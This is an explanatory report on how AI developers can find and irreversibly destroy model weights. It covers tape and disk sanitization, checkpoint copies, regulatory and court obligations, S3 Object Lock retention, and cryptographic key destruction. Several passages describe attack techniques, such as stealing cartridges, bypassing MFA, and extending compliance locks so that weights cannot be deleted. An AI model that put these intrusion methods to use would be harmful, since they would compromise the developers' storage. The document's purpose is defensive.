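iTnews' *CBA lost backup tapes with 20m customers' details* lists several other cases of tapes lost in transit between buildings. Bank of America lost tapes in 2005, affecting about 1.2 million US federal employees, and Time Warner lost a container of 40 tapes the same year. The Malaysian bank CIMB lost several tapes in 2017. We can't tell from these cases how often tapes go missing, because nobody knows how many trips ended safely. But these are large companies with strong reasons to be careful, so a developer shouldn't assume that its own courier and vault will never lose a tape.

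### Stealing a cartridge

An offline copy lets a thief steal the weights by taking the physical media. Copying the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-parameter model over a one-gigabit connection takes about four and a half hours, during which network monitoring might detect the transfer. An LTO cartridge can hold nine copies of those weights and fits in a coat pocket. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that thieves take media both from storage and in transit, and that some steal whatever they find while others target a specific item.

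The theft may also go unnoticed for a long time. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend auditing sensitive storage systems at least every three months, so on that schedule a tape could be missing for most of a quarter before anyone looked for it. A barcode scan shows only that a cartridge with the right label is in the slot, so it could miss a substitute. Someone could also take a tape home, copy it in about ten hours and return it the next morning.

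Stealing an offline copy requires a thief to be there in person and risk arrest. Souppaya and colleagues observe that most ransomware attacks are remote, and that controls on physical access mainly protect against insiders. An offline copy is therefore a good defence against ransomware gangs, but it gives a dishonest employee or a foreign intelligence service another copy to steal. Encrypting the tape removes most of this danger as long as the key is kept elsewhere, and a developer should not send unencrypted weights to a vault.

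For sensitive tapes, Chandramouli and Hibbard also suggest considering radio tags, satellite trackers and tamper protection. A tracker can help recover a lost container, but it can't show whether anyone copied the tapes inside. For extremely sensitive data, they suggest considering media that destroy themselves, either automatically or on a remote command. A developer would then not have to find the tapes, transport them and shred them. But they warn that an attacker could also trigger the mechanism, and a remote command would expose the backup to the kind of attack that the air gap was supposed to prevent.

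## What counts as destroying model weights

A developer has destroyed a model's weights only when no copy remains from which anyone could recover a working model. The developer has to find every disk, tape and server that holds the weights, erase or destroy each one so that the weights can't be recovered, and make sure that nothing it keeps, such as an older checkpoint, could replace the destroyed model.

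### Measures that leave the weights intact

Ordinary file deletion, called unlinking, removes only the file's index entry, so recovery software can often read the data back. Amazon S3's delete markers also leave the weights in the bucket.

Revoking access only changes who may open the file. An administrator who can revoke a permission can usually restore it, and so can an intruder with that administrator's login.

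Retiring a model means the developer stops offering it to users. Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, agree to withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable and no milder restriction is enough. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include model recalls, take effect on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A withdrawn model's weights can still remain in the developer's storage indefinitely.

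Moving the weights offline also preserves a working copy.

These measures are still useful in an emergency because they are fast and reversible. A developer that suspects a theft in progress can revoke access within minutes, then take longer to decide whether to destroy anything.

### Clear, purge and destroy

The standard US guidance on erasing storage devices is NIST's SP 800-88. Its second revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. The right method therefore depends on who might try to recover the data. The July 2025 draft sorts the methods into three categories, and the final September version keeps them, according to a summary by BitRaser, which sells erasure software. For most technical details, NIST (2025) now refers readers to outside standards such as IEEE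 2883.

Clearing a device means replacing the data in every location that a user can address, usually by overwriting it. This protects against someone who plugs in the device and runs recovery software. Some organizations used to overwrite disks as many as 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because the extra passes add very little protection.

Clearing is unreliable on flash drives because they have spare memory cells and move data around to spread wear. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage, of which the user can access only 900 GB. Old data may remain in the other 124 GB after the user overwrites the rest. That is enough space for a 62-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, although the leftover data would more likely be scattered fragments.

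Purging makes recovery infeasible even for a well-equipped laboratory, but may leave the device usable. The usual method is a sanitize command built into the drive, which also reaches the spare cells. The owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it correctly. Another method is degaussing, which erases magnetic media with a strong magnetic field. Some newer magnetic media need a stronger field than existing degaussers can produce, and degaussing can break a flash drive without erasing it.

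Destroying makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the device unable to store data. Bending the device or shooting a hole through it doesn't qualify, because a laboratory may be able to read the undamaged parts.

| Medium | Clear | Purge | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic disk | Overwrite all the space the user can reach | Sanitize command, or a strong enough degausser | Burn, melt or disintegrate |
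| Flash drive | Overwrite, but this can miss spare cells | Sanitize command | Burn, melt or disintegrate |
| Rewritable tape | Overwrite the whole tape | Strong enough degausser | Burn, melt or disintegrate |
| WORM tape | Not possible | Strong enough degausser | Burn, melt or disintegrate |
| Cloud storage | Overwrite, unless a lock prevents it | Key destruction, perhaps the only option | Not available to the customer |

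Weights that a foreign intelligence service might want call for purging or destruction. Shredding is a common way to destroy tapes, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverizing anything except the least sensitive data, because even a small fragment of modern media can hold a lot of data. A fragment would probably reveal less of use from a model's weights than from customer records. A 2-millimetre square of LTO-9 tape holds about 5.5 MB, which could be several thousand complete customer records but is fewer than three million of a model's trillion weights. Still, a developer that follows the guidance would degauss or burn the tapes.

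### Finding every copy

Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organization already knows where its sensitive data is. Finding model weights may well be harder than erasing them. The sizes below are for a one-trillion-parameter model.

| Kind of copy | Size | Why a search could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from training | 14 TB each | Each consists of many shards, and one run leaves many checkpoints |
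| Replicas and backups | 2 to 14 TB each | Storage systems make them automatically, often at other sites |
| Compressed versions | 0.5 TB at 4 bits per weight | They have different names and a quarter of the usual size |
| Fine-tuned versions | 2 TB, or a few GB if only the changes are saved | Other teams may have made them for their own projects |
| Copies on inference servers | 0.5 to 2 TB per running copy | A server's local disk may keep the weights after the model stops |
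| Copies held by partners | Any of the above | The developer can't search another company's machines |

A compressed version stores each weight with fewer bits, so it runs on cheaper hardware and is easier to steal. It usually performs almost as well as the original, so destroying the model means destroying its compressed versions too.

Inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, load the weights into memory. Ordinary memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so switching off the servers removes those copies, but not any that a server saved to its own disk to speed up restarts. Signatories of the EU code commit to decrypting unreleased weights only into non-persistent memory, or to using an equivalent safeguard. If they do this consistently, no readable copy should remain on the servers' disks.

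Partners include cloud companies that host a model and outside evaluators that test it. The EU code lets signatories give evaluators access through an online interface, on the developer's premises or on hardware that the developer supplies, and none of these requires handing over a copy of the weights. A cloud company that runs the model on its own servers holds a copy. The developer then needs a contract that requires the company to delete the weights on request and document the deletion, and the developer still has to trust that the company's account is true.

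The EU code also calls for signatories to keep a secure registry of every device and location where they store unreleased weights. In an emergency, a registry compiled in advance is far more useful than a search. To support destruction, it would also have to list the compressed and fine-tuned versions of each base model. The registry would help a thief find the weights, so it needs strong protection.

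A developer can also limit the number of places to search for copies. Even the basic security standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary safety commitments, called for strict rules on copying weights and limited their storage to approved systems.

Distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs, are harder to classify. A distilled model contains none of the original's weights, so a developer can destroy the original without destroying the distilled model. But if the original had a dangerous capability, the distilled model may have it too, so the developer has to test the distilled model separately.

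### When yesterday's checkpoint survives

Deleting a model's final weights does not destroy the model in any useful sense if a late checkpoint survives. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days, saving a checkpoint every day, then finds that the final model is dangerous and deletes it, but the checkpoint from day 89 survives. That checkpoint has been through almost 99% of the training and can probably do nearly everything the final model could. If its optimizer state also survives, anyone with the training data and enough computing power can repeat the missing day.

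It is harder to say how far back the deletion has to go. Anthropic's version 2.2 offers a rough yardstick, although the company used it to decide when to run full safety tests. One trigger was a fourfold increase in "effective compute" since the last fully tested model. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with improvements in method. If the 90-day run used computing power at a constant rate, it reached a quarter of its total computation between days 22 and 23. By this yardstick, the 68 checkpoints from day 23 onwards are in the same class as the final model, and the developer would have to destroy all of them.

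Testing the old checkpoints directly would be better, because a dangerous ability may already be present on day 15, or it may appear late in training, in which case the developer could safely keep more checkpoints. An early checkpoint that passes the tests still gives whoever holds it a head start on training the dangerous model again.

After the weights are destroyed, the developer could still train the model again from scratch if it has the data and the code, but this would be expensive.

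### When the base model survives

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, for example to make it better at chemistry. Developers often save only the changes. In a common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the change to a *d* × *d* table of weights is the product of a *d* × *r* table and an *r* × *d* table, where *r* is small, so the developer saves 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*². If *d* is 8,192 and *r* is 16, that is 262,144 numbers instead of about 67 million, or 1/256 as many. At that ratio, the changes to a trillion-parameter model take up about 8 GB, and they are useless without the base model.

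If the fine-tuning made a harmless base model dangerous, the developer can keep the base and destroy the small file. It must also destroy any full-size version that someone has merged the changes into. The small file is easy to overlook and very easy to steal, because copying it over a one-gigabit connection takes about a minute, compared with hours for the full weights. If the base model is publicly available, destroying the small file is the developer's only option, because nobody can recall the base.

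Deleting a fine-tuned model's weights does not remove the danger if the base model is dangerous. For example, safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so a developer that destroys the released model but keeps the version from before safety training has kept the more dangerous of the two. Such versions may well exist, because signatories of the EU code agree to let evaluators test the version with the fewest safeguards.

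### Anthropic's commitment to delete weights

In version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised to delete weights that it could not secure. The promise applied to models capable enough to need the company's ASL-3 security standard, meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing weights. If Anthropic could not meet the standard immediately, it would first take interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network. If those measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights."

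Anthropic expected deletion to be necessary only rarely. It promised to act promptly but set no deadline, and it did not say whether deletion would cover backups, earlier checkpoints or fine-tuned versions. It did treat storing a dangerous model as a risk, even if nobody used it.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer promises to delete weights under any circumstances, as of version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8. In the changelog, Anthropic calls the February version a comprehensive rewrite but doesn't mention removing the promise. It still commits to delaying development and deployment in certain situations, plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, and can still delete weights if it chooses.

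Anthropic says the rewrite responds to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument applies to deletion when a rival keeps a similar model under weaker security, because a thief could steal the rival's model instead. It is much weaker when the developer is well ahead of its rivals, because its own copies are the only ones worth stealing.

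### The EU code's "securely deleted"

Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to protect a model's weights until they have made the weights publicly available or "securely deleted" them. The European Commission publishes the official text in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this clause.

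The clause gives developers a financial reason to delete old models, since a retired model in storage still needs protection, but it doesn't require deletion or set a deadline. That reason may not last, because the code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are publicly available. As open models improve, the duty to protect an old model can lapse without anyone deleting it.

The code's glossary doesn't define "securely deleted", although a developer's security duties depend on it. A developer could unlink the files and claim to have met the condition. Under a more careful reading, the developer would have to purge or destroy every copy, including backups. The code also leaves unclear which versions must be deleted, because it generally uses "model" to cover several versions, including fine-tuned ones. Deleting one version probably ends the duties for that version only.

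### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models because of how they obtained the training data. In 2021 it gave Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, 90 days to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, set the same deadline for deleting algorithms built with data the company had collected from children without their parents' permission.

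The December 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was stricter. It gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the images from its facial recognition system and any models derived from them. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies that had received the material to delete it.

These orders apply only to models trained at least partly on unlawfully collected data, such as photos, whether or not the models are dangerous. The deadlines of 45 and 90 days leave enough time to fetch tapes from a vault, but a developer that expects a theft may have only hours to destroy its weights.

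### Orders to preserve data

Courts can also forbid deletion. In US litigation, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, a federal court can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable, or rule against that party outright.

In May 2025, a judge in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. The order covered logs, not weights, but it overrode OpenAI's normal deletion schedule for new logs until late September.

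Weights can also be evidence, because experts in a copyright case may need the model to test whether it can reproduce protected text. In its original complaint, the newspaper also asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. A defendant in that position may have to preserve a model until the case ends and then destroy it.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with a group of authors in September 2025 shows how the two duties can overlap. The company agreed to destroy the pirated book files it downloaded, subject to its duties to preserve evidence in other cases. The settlement did not require Anthropic to destroy any models.

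A developer that considers a model too dangerous to keep but has a duty to preserve it should ask the court before deleting anything. It could propose keeping one encrypted copy offline, perhaps with a neutral custodian, and destroying the rest. That would preserve the evidence and leave thieves only one target, but the model would not count as destroyed until the last copy was gone.

### Stolen and published copies

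No command or court order can reliably recall weights that a thief has taken or that the developer has published.

Deletion therefore helps most before a theft. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a thief already has the weights and, if not, a 10% chance that one will steal them later. If the developer keeps the weights, the chance that a thief ends up with them is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. If it destroys all its copies today, the chance falls to 20%. The benefit shrinks towards zero as the developer becomes more certain that a theft has already happened.

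After a confirmed theft, deleting the weights may even do harm. The developer may need the model to find out what the thief can do with it, to recognize its outputs and to test defences against it. The EU code requires signatories to report a theft of weights to the Commission's AI Office within five days of learning of it, and later to provide an analysis of the cause. Wiping the servers from which the thief took the weights may erase the evidence the developer needs for that analysis.

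## Why a locked copy cannot be destroyed on demand

A developer that keeps a checkpoint under a strict retention lock can't also guarantee to destroy it at short notice. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The locked copy is readable, or the key that decrypts it will last as long as the copy does.
2. Nobody can delete the copy before its retention date, whoever asks.
3. The developer may need the weights gone before that date.

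If all three premises are true, the developer may one day have to destroy the model while a working copy remains that nobody can delete. A developer that wants to guarantee it can destroy the model has to make one of the premises false or keep its weights out of locked storage.

### Two identical requests

An exception that let the rightful owner delete locked backups would also work for anyone who had stolen the owner's login. Suppose a developer's security chief discovers that intruders are copying weights out of the network, and sends the storage system a request to delete every checkpoint permanently. An extortionist who has stolen the security chief's login could send the same request to leave the developer with no backups. Both requests would list the same files and carry the same valid credentials.

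The storage system can check credentials but not intentions, so it can't distinguish an extortionist's deletion request from an identical one sent by the security chief. Any rule must therefore allow both or block both. Allowing them lets the extortionist wipe out the backups, while blocking them prevents the security chief from destroying the weights.

Further checks help only if the extortionist fails them, and real attackers have passed some strict ones. Microsoft reports that the Storm-0501 group took over an administrator account that had no second login factor, so the group could register its own at sign-in and then pass every check for a second factor. The victim company also accepted administrator logins only from certain company machines, so the group moved between machines until a login worked.

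In *Self-Securing Storage* (2000), Strunk, Goodson and colleagues argued for distrusting administrators because intruders can impersonate them. They built a storage server that kept old versions of every file for a guaranteed period, whatever commands it received. They wrote that permanent deletion by any method other than ageing "would be unsafe". They also acknowledged that sensitive old data becomes harder to protect when nobody can delete it selectively. As a compromise, users could hide an old version from everyone except the administrator, but the data stayed on the disk.

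Strunk and colleagues did allow an administrator to erase old versions early, using either a well-protected cryptographic key or a physical switch on the device. The switch would let the security chief erase data while keeping out a remote extortionist, who has no physical access to the machine. It would not stop a dishonest employee, and cloud customers could not use it because they have no physical access either.

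### How many copies, and for how long

If a developer saves *k* checkpoints a day and locks each for *L* days, about *kL* copies cannot be deleted at any given time, and the newest stays locked for another *L* days. For a trillion-parameter model with 14 TB checkpoints, the locked copies total about 14*kL* TB.

| Schedule and lock | Undeletable copies | Total size | Wait until the last copy unlocks |
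|---|---|---|---|
| One a day, 30-day lock | 30 | 420 TB | 30 days |
| One an hour, 30-day lock | 720 | About 10,000 TB (10 petabytes) | 30 days |
| One a week, 30-day lock | 4 or 5 | 56 to 70 TB | 23 to 30 days |
| One a day, 7-day lock | 7 | 98 TB | 7 days |

Saving checkpoints less often reduces the storage bill but hardly affects the wait. Only a shorter lock does that.

Suppose the developer saves a copy of the weights every day and locks each copy for 30 days, then stops training and decides to destroy the model just after a save. One copy unlocks each day, so after 29 days the developer has deleted all but the newest. That copy has had the most training and is enough to run the model, so the first 29 deletions add very little safety.

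Event holds leave more copies locked, because the retention countdown starts only when the hold is released. Amazon S3 has offered them since September 8, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026). AWS's *Flexibly control Amazon S3 Object Lock retention based on real business events* recommends a 30-day countdown as a defence against ransomware, since an intruder who releases the hold still has to wait 30 days to delete anything. The developer has to wait too, so if it has saved a checkpoint every day for 90 days and released none of the holds, all 90 copies stay locked for another 30 days after it decides to destroy them.

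The developer can't get around this by cutting the duration from 30 days to one just before releasing the hold. While a hold is active, S3 keeps moving the retain-until date forward, so that in this case it stays 30 days ahead, and never moves it back. In an example from AWS, an owner halves a two-year duration and the date doesn't change.

Many organizations also have S3 copy their files automatically to a second bucket. S3 copies the locks too, so the daily schedule in the table would leave 60 undeletable copies. When the owner releases an event hold on the original, the second copy's countdown starts only when the release reaches it, usually within minutes. The developer has to wait for the later of the two expiry dates.

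### Ways out

A developer that can't delete a locked copy of its model weights may still be able to make the copy unreadable by destroying the encryption key. AWS's *Object Lock considerations* warns customers that a lock does not protect the key, and that files may become unreadable if someone deletes it. The developer has to set up a key it can destroy before the upload, because S3 does not allow anyone to change a file's encryption while the file is locked. S3's default encryption is unsuitable because it uses keys that Amazon manages and the customer can't destroy. Google blocks key destruction for keys in its own key service, as described earlier.

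If the security chief can make a backup unreadable by deleting its encryption key, an extortionist with the chief's login could do the same, so the backup is only as safe as the key.

The developer can also change who may delete the backup. Deletion can require something the extortionist is unlikely to have, such as the consent of several people, or a waiting period can give the real owner time to object. The system can then refuse the extortionist's request and still grant the security chief's. But the developer can no longer be sure that nobody can delete the backup, and a waiting period also delays the security chief.

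A developer can also shorten the lock. Strunk and colleagues call the guaranteed period a "detection window", because administrators have that long to notice an intrusion while the old data still exists. For a locked checkpoint, this period is also the longest wait for destruction, so a developer that wants 30 days to notice an attack may have to wait up to 30 days to destroy the checkpoint.

Whether a shorter lock is enough depends on why the weights must be destroyed. The Federal Trade Commission gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete its models. A developer under a similar order could meet that deadline with a 30-day lock but not with a 90-day lock. No available lock is short enough for a theft in progress, because the shortest lock S3 allows is one day and a thief can copy the weights within hours.

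A sceptic could reply that a developer may never need to destroy weights in a hurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Attackers routinely target backups, however. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 5% chance that an intruder tries to delete the backups with an administrator's login, and a 0.5% chance that the developer urgently needs to destroy a model. The lock is then worth having unless failing to destroy the model would do more than ten times as much harm as losing the backups.

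This is a good argument for locking ordinary models, but it is weaker for the most dangerous ones. Losing every backup costs the developer roughly the price of retraining, while the harm from a stolen model has no such limit. The public record is also a poor guide to the risk, because a developer may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. The same report warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

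For models whose weights it may have to destroy, the developer may prefer not to lock the weights. It could lock the training code and data, and keep the weights offline or in storage where it can delete them. It would then have to protect the weights from ransomware by other means, or accept the risk of having to retrain.

### Locks that last too long

A lock can also last longer than the developer intended. On S3, anyone with permission to set a retention period can also extend one, up to a maximum of 100 years, and in compliance mode the extension cannot be reversed. Google Cloud has the same maximum, but its retention period covers a whole bucket, so a single change extends the lock on every checkpoint in it.

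The storage services allow extensions because a longer lock can't help someone who wants to delete data, but it can help someone who wants the data to survive. An intruder who has found a developer's checkpoints but not yet copied them could extend their locks by decades, and the developer could no longer delete them. An insider who opposes the destruction of a model could do the same. Extending a lock is less useful to an extortionist, who can't reverse the extension and so can't offer to do so in exchange for payment.

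Keinan (2025), in *The risks of S3 Object Lock*, describes a variant that runs up the victim's storage bill. The intruder creates a new bucket with a long compliance lock and fills it with huge files, or with material that is illegal to possess. The victim then pays thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a month for data it can't delete unless it closes the whole account, after spending weeks or months moving everything else to a new one. Keinan, who writes for the cloud consultancy DoiT, cites no case of this happening, but the attack uses only standard features. He advises companies that don't need Object Lock to block it.

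A mistake can also make a backup impossible to delete. In *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, a user of AWS's support forum describes accidentally putting a backup with unlimited retention into a vault with a six-day retention setting and a compliance lock. The six days were probably a minimum, because AWS rejects backups whose retention period exceeds a vault's maximum. One reply explained that nobody, including AWS, could change the lock.

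Settings can also combine in ways the owner doesn't expect. In the Veeam forum thread *Cannot delete immutable backups from wasabi*, brettyj asked why backups were still locked when the storage setting was 30 days. A Veeam product manager explained that the software locks monthly backups for as long as the customer has chosen to keep them, in this case three months. A developer with the same settings could plan for a 30-day wait and find out in an emergency that some copies were locked for three months.

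AWS has published a tool that checks a customer's files each week and automatically extends any lock whose remaining time is about to fall below a chosen minimum. It also places every current file version in its scope under compliance mode, including files that had no lock before. If each checkpoint has its own file name, they all count as current, so the tool would keep renewing their locks indefinitely. The developer would have to stop the tool or remove the checkpoints from its scope before the locks could start to run out.

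Some services give owners time to catch an error. AWS says its backup service requires at least 72 hours between setting up a vault's compliance lock and making it permanent. But a compliance lock on an individual file in S3, AWS's storage service, takes effect immediately.

### Capping the retention period

An owner can limit how far ahead anyone may set a retention date. On S3, the owner does this by adding a condition to the bucket's policy, the list of rules about who may do what there. S3 then rejects any request for a new date beyond the limit. AWS's sample policy sets the limit at 10 days, but a developer that wants 30-day locks would set it at 30.

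The cap limits the length of each request but not the total time a copy can stay locked. An intruder could keep renewing a 30-day lock, but the last renewal would expire within 30 days of the developer shutting the intruder out. The cap is useful because a lock could otherwise last a century, but there are several ways around it.

AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3* shows that an access policy can limit the number of retention days set by an upload or a change to a file's lock, but not by a change to the bucket's default retention period. Dell's *ECS*, a support article on a storage product that copies S3's interface, explains that policies can't restrict the default's lock mode either, because the mode is in the body of the request, which they can't read. An intruder could therefore set the default to 100 years, and new checkpoints uploaded without their own retention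 date would probably get that default despite the policy's limit. Checkpoints already in the bucket would keep their old dates. The remedy is to forbid almost everyone from changing the default.

Event holds can also outlast the cap, because S3 automatically moves the retain-until date forward while a hold is active, so there is no new request to reject. AWS suggests a separate condition to control who may place them. Legal holds also need their own restriction, though they are less of a threat because they are easy to lift.

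A bucket policy also covers only its own bucket. An intruder who can read a checkpoint and create buckets could copy the checkpoint into a new bucket and lock it there for a century. A company can prevent this with a resource control policy, which applies across many accounts. According to AWS, no account administrator can override it. Keinan points out that such policies don't cover the management account, which controls all the others, so the company shouldn't store checkpoints there.

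The most serious weakness is that someone can remove the cap. Anyone with permission to replace the bucket policy can delete it, and whoever runs the company's central account can presumably change a resource control policy. An intruder with that level of access needs only a few minutes to remove the cap and extend the locks. The developer can restore the cap afterwards but can't shorten the locks.

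AWS's backup service has a stronger cap, because a vault's maximum retention period is part of its lock. In AWS's example, a vault accepts only backups with a retention period of five to seven weeks. Once the cooling-off period has passed, nobody can raise the maximum. AWS also rejects any change to the retention period of a backup already in a locked vault, so an intruder can't extend it.

Other providers also have ways to limit retention periods. IBM's *BucketProtection / Attribute / maximum_retention* describes a setting that makes an upload fail if its retention period exceeds the bucket's maximum. Google lets a company restrict its buckets to a list of approved retention periods, but Turbot's *GCP > Project > Organization Policy > Retention policy duration in seconds* notes that without such a list, a bucket's retention period can be any length.

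## Destroying the encryption key instead of the copy

If a developer encrypts a checkpoint before uploading it and later destroys every copy of the key, the storage system will keep the 14 TB of data until the retention date, but nobody will be able to recover the model from it.

Boneh and Lipton (1996), in *A Revocable Backup System*, worked out this method for backup tapes. Many institutions at the time copied their whole file system to tape every month or so and kept the tapes indefinitely, sometimes in another building. When a user deleted a file, old copies remained on the tapes. An operator could mount each tape and erase the file from it, but this was slow and might miss a copy.

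Boneh and Lipton's system generated a random key for each protected file and encrypted the file before writing it to tape. The key stayed on the live system, where only the operating system could read it. To erase the file from all the tapes, the system deleted the key, so nobody had to mount the tapes. Boneh and Lipton kept the key even from the file's owner, because a court could order an owner who knew it to reveal it.

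The system could also erase old copies on a schedule. If a user set it to create a new key every month and keep 12 old ones, each new key caused the oldest to be deleted, and backups more than a year old became unreadable. A developer could erase its routine checkpoints in the same way. The keys also need backups, which Boneh and Lipton encrypted with a master key. A surviving backup of a deleted key would undo the erasure.

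### How to encrypt a checkpoint

The layout below applies Boneh and Lipton's idea to locked cloud storage and does not describe any particular company's system.

1. For each new checkpoint, a hardware security module generates a random 256-bit data key and passes it to the training machines.
2. Each machine encrypts its shards with the data key before they leave the machine.
3. The machines upload the encrypted shards, or ciphertext, to storage in compliance mode.
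4. The module encrypts the data key with a wrapping key that stays in hardware the developer controls, away from the storage account. The developer stores the wrapped data key beside the shards.
5. The machines erase their readable copies of the data key.
6. To restore the checkpoint, an authorized person has the module unwrap the data key.
7. To destroy the checkpoint, the developer destroys every copy of the wrapping key.

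After the last step, the shards and the wrapped data key are still in locked storage, but neither is usable without the wrapping key. The developer has to erase only 32 bytes instead of 14 TB. Chandramouli and Hibbard say this kind of erasure takes a fraction of a second, although deciding to erase the key will take longer, as will any waiting period that the key service imposes.

Destroying the key also works for copies that the developer can't find. In the earlier example of a checkpoint spread over sixteen tapes, roughly one attempt in seven missed a tape. If the shards on that tape are encrypted, missing it no longer matters, but the developer now has to find every copy of the key. There should be far fewer of these, but a 32-byte key is much easier to hide or overlook than a tape.

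### How much one key should cover

Destroying a wrapping key makes everything encrypted under it unreadable, so the developer has to decide before the first upload which checkpoints it might want to destroy separately.

| One wrapping key for each | What the developer can destroy separately | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Any single checkpoint | A 90-day run with daily checkpoints needs 90 keys |
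| Training run | The whole run | The early checkpoints go with the late ones |
| Account | Everything in the account | Destroying one model destroys the backups of all the others |

Giving each checkpoint its own data key is not enough to let the developer destroy one checkpoint and keep the rest. If one wrapping key protects all 90 data keys and the wrapped keys are in locked storage, the developer can't delete any of them. It can only destroy the wrapping key and lose the whole run. It could instead keep the wrapped keys in an ordinary database and delete them individually, but it would then have to delete them from every backup of that database too.

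Using a separate wrapping key for each checkpoint also has a drawback. By the rough yardstick described earlier, a developer that finds its final model dangerous would have to destroy the 68 checkpoints from day 23 onwards. If each key destruction independently has a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all 68 work is 0.999⁶⁸, or about 93%. One key per week is a reasonable compromise. The developer would then have to destroy ten keys, with a 99% chance that all ten destructions work, and would lose only the day 22 checkpoint unnecessarily.

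Boneh and Lipton describe another arrangement, which they credit to the cryptographer Steven Bellovin. Each key is calculated from the one before by a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Whoever holds the key for day 23 can calculate the keys for all later days but none of the earlier ones, so the system can make old backups unreadable by replacing an old key with its successor.

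A developer with a dangerous model needs the opposite, because it has to destroy the late checkpoints. It can run the chain backwards by choosing the key for day 90 at random and calculating each earlier key from the later one, so that *k*₈₉ = *f*(*k*₉₀), and so on down to *k*₁. To destroy everything from day 23 onwards, it calculates and keeps *k*₂₂, then erases *k*₉₀ and any other keys after *k*₂₂ that are still in use. It can still read the first 22 checkpoints. The developer has one long-term secret to protect instead of 90, but a thief who gets *k*₉₀ can read the whole run. The saving in storage is trivial, since 90 separate keys take up less than 3 KB.

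### NIST's conditions

SP 800-88, the NIST guidance described earlier, calls this method cryptographic erase and treats it as a form of purging. In the July 2025 draft of Revision 2, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise considering it under these conditions:

- The owner encrypted all the data, including any virtual copies, before storing it.
- The owner knows where the device keeps the encryption key or its wrapping key, and can erase those places.
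- The owner erases every copy of the keys that encrypted the data.
- If wrapping keys protect those keys, the owner can erase the wrapping keys.
- The user can clearly identify and use the device's command for the erasure.

They advise against the method if the owner stored, or may have stored, sensitive data on the device before turning on encryption, unless someone erased the device in between.

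The wrapped data key stays in locked storage, so the layout above meets these conditions only if a wrapped key doesn't count as a surviving copy of the key. It presumably doesn't, since erasing the wrapping key would otherwise have little point.

The draft warns about keys that exist outside the storage device, such as in a backup or with an escrow agent (someone who holds a spare key), because anyone who finds one can read the data again. A developer's wrapping key is always outside the device. According to NIST's September 2025 announcement, the final version lets owners use a wider range of keys and clarifies when externally managed keys are potentially acceptable. It also calls for a minimum security strength of 128 bits and detailed records of the encryption settings, how the owner handled the keys and any errors, according to BitRaser's summary.

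Examining the storage can't confirm that the key was destroyed, because the encrypted data looks the same before and after. A failed attempt to decrypt the data shows that one copy of the key is gone, but other copies may exist. NIST's glossary entry *zeroization* defines destroying a key as leaving no information about its value recoverable. A developer can support a claim to have done this with the security module's logs and a complete history of the key's copies, but can't prove it.

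When software manages the keys, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend combining key destruction with another method unless the owner is confident about every copy. For a locked checkpoint, the obvious second method is ordinary deletion, so the developer destroys the key immediately and deletes the ciphertext as each lock expires. The developer will have to rely on general guidance, because SNIA, a storage industry association, lists the IEEE standard for erasing cloud and virtual storage as still under development.

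### Readable copies and leftover keys

Destroying a key has no effect on copies that the key never encrypted. If a developer destroys the wrapping key while 200 servers are running the model, those servers still have readable weights in memory, and so do any training machines that haven't shut down. A compressed or fine-tuned version also survives if another team has saved it unencrypted or under that team's own key. Similarly, in Boneh and Lipton's system, if a user moved or copied a protected file, the new file was no longer protected and went to tape unencrypted.

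Leftover data keys are harder to find than leftover weights. The wrapping key can stay inside the security module, but the machines that encrypt or restore the shards need the data key in memory. If a machine crashes and its operating system writes its memory to disk, the data key may be written too. Anyone who finds it can decrypt the checkpoint without the wrapping key. If 1,000 machines handle the same data key and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaving a copy behind, the chance of at least one leftover copy is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

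The developer can reduce the damage by giving each machine a different data key for its own shards and wrapping all 1,000 data keys with the checkpoint's wrapping key. Each leftover data key then decrypts only a thousandth of the checkpoint, which is of little use to a thief. When machines restore a checkpoint, each must likewise receive only the key for its own shards, or one machine could end up with all the keys.

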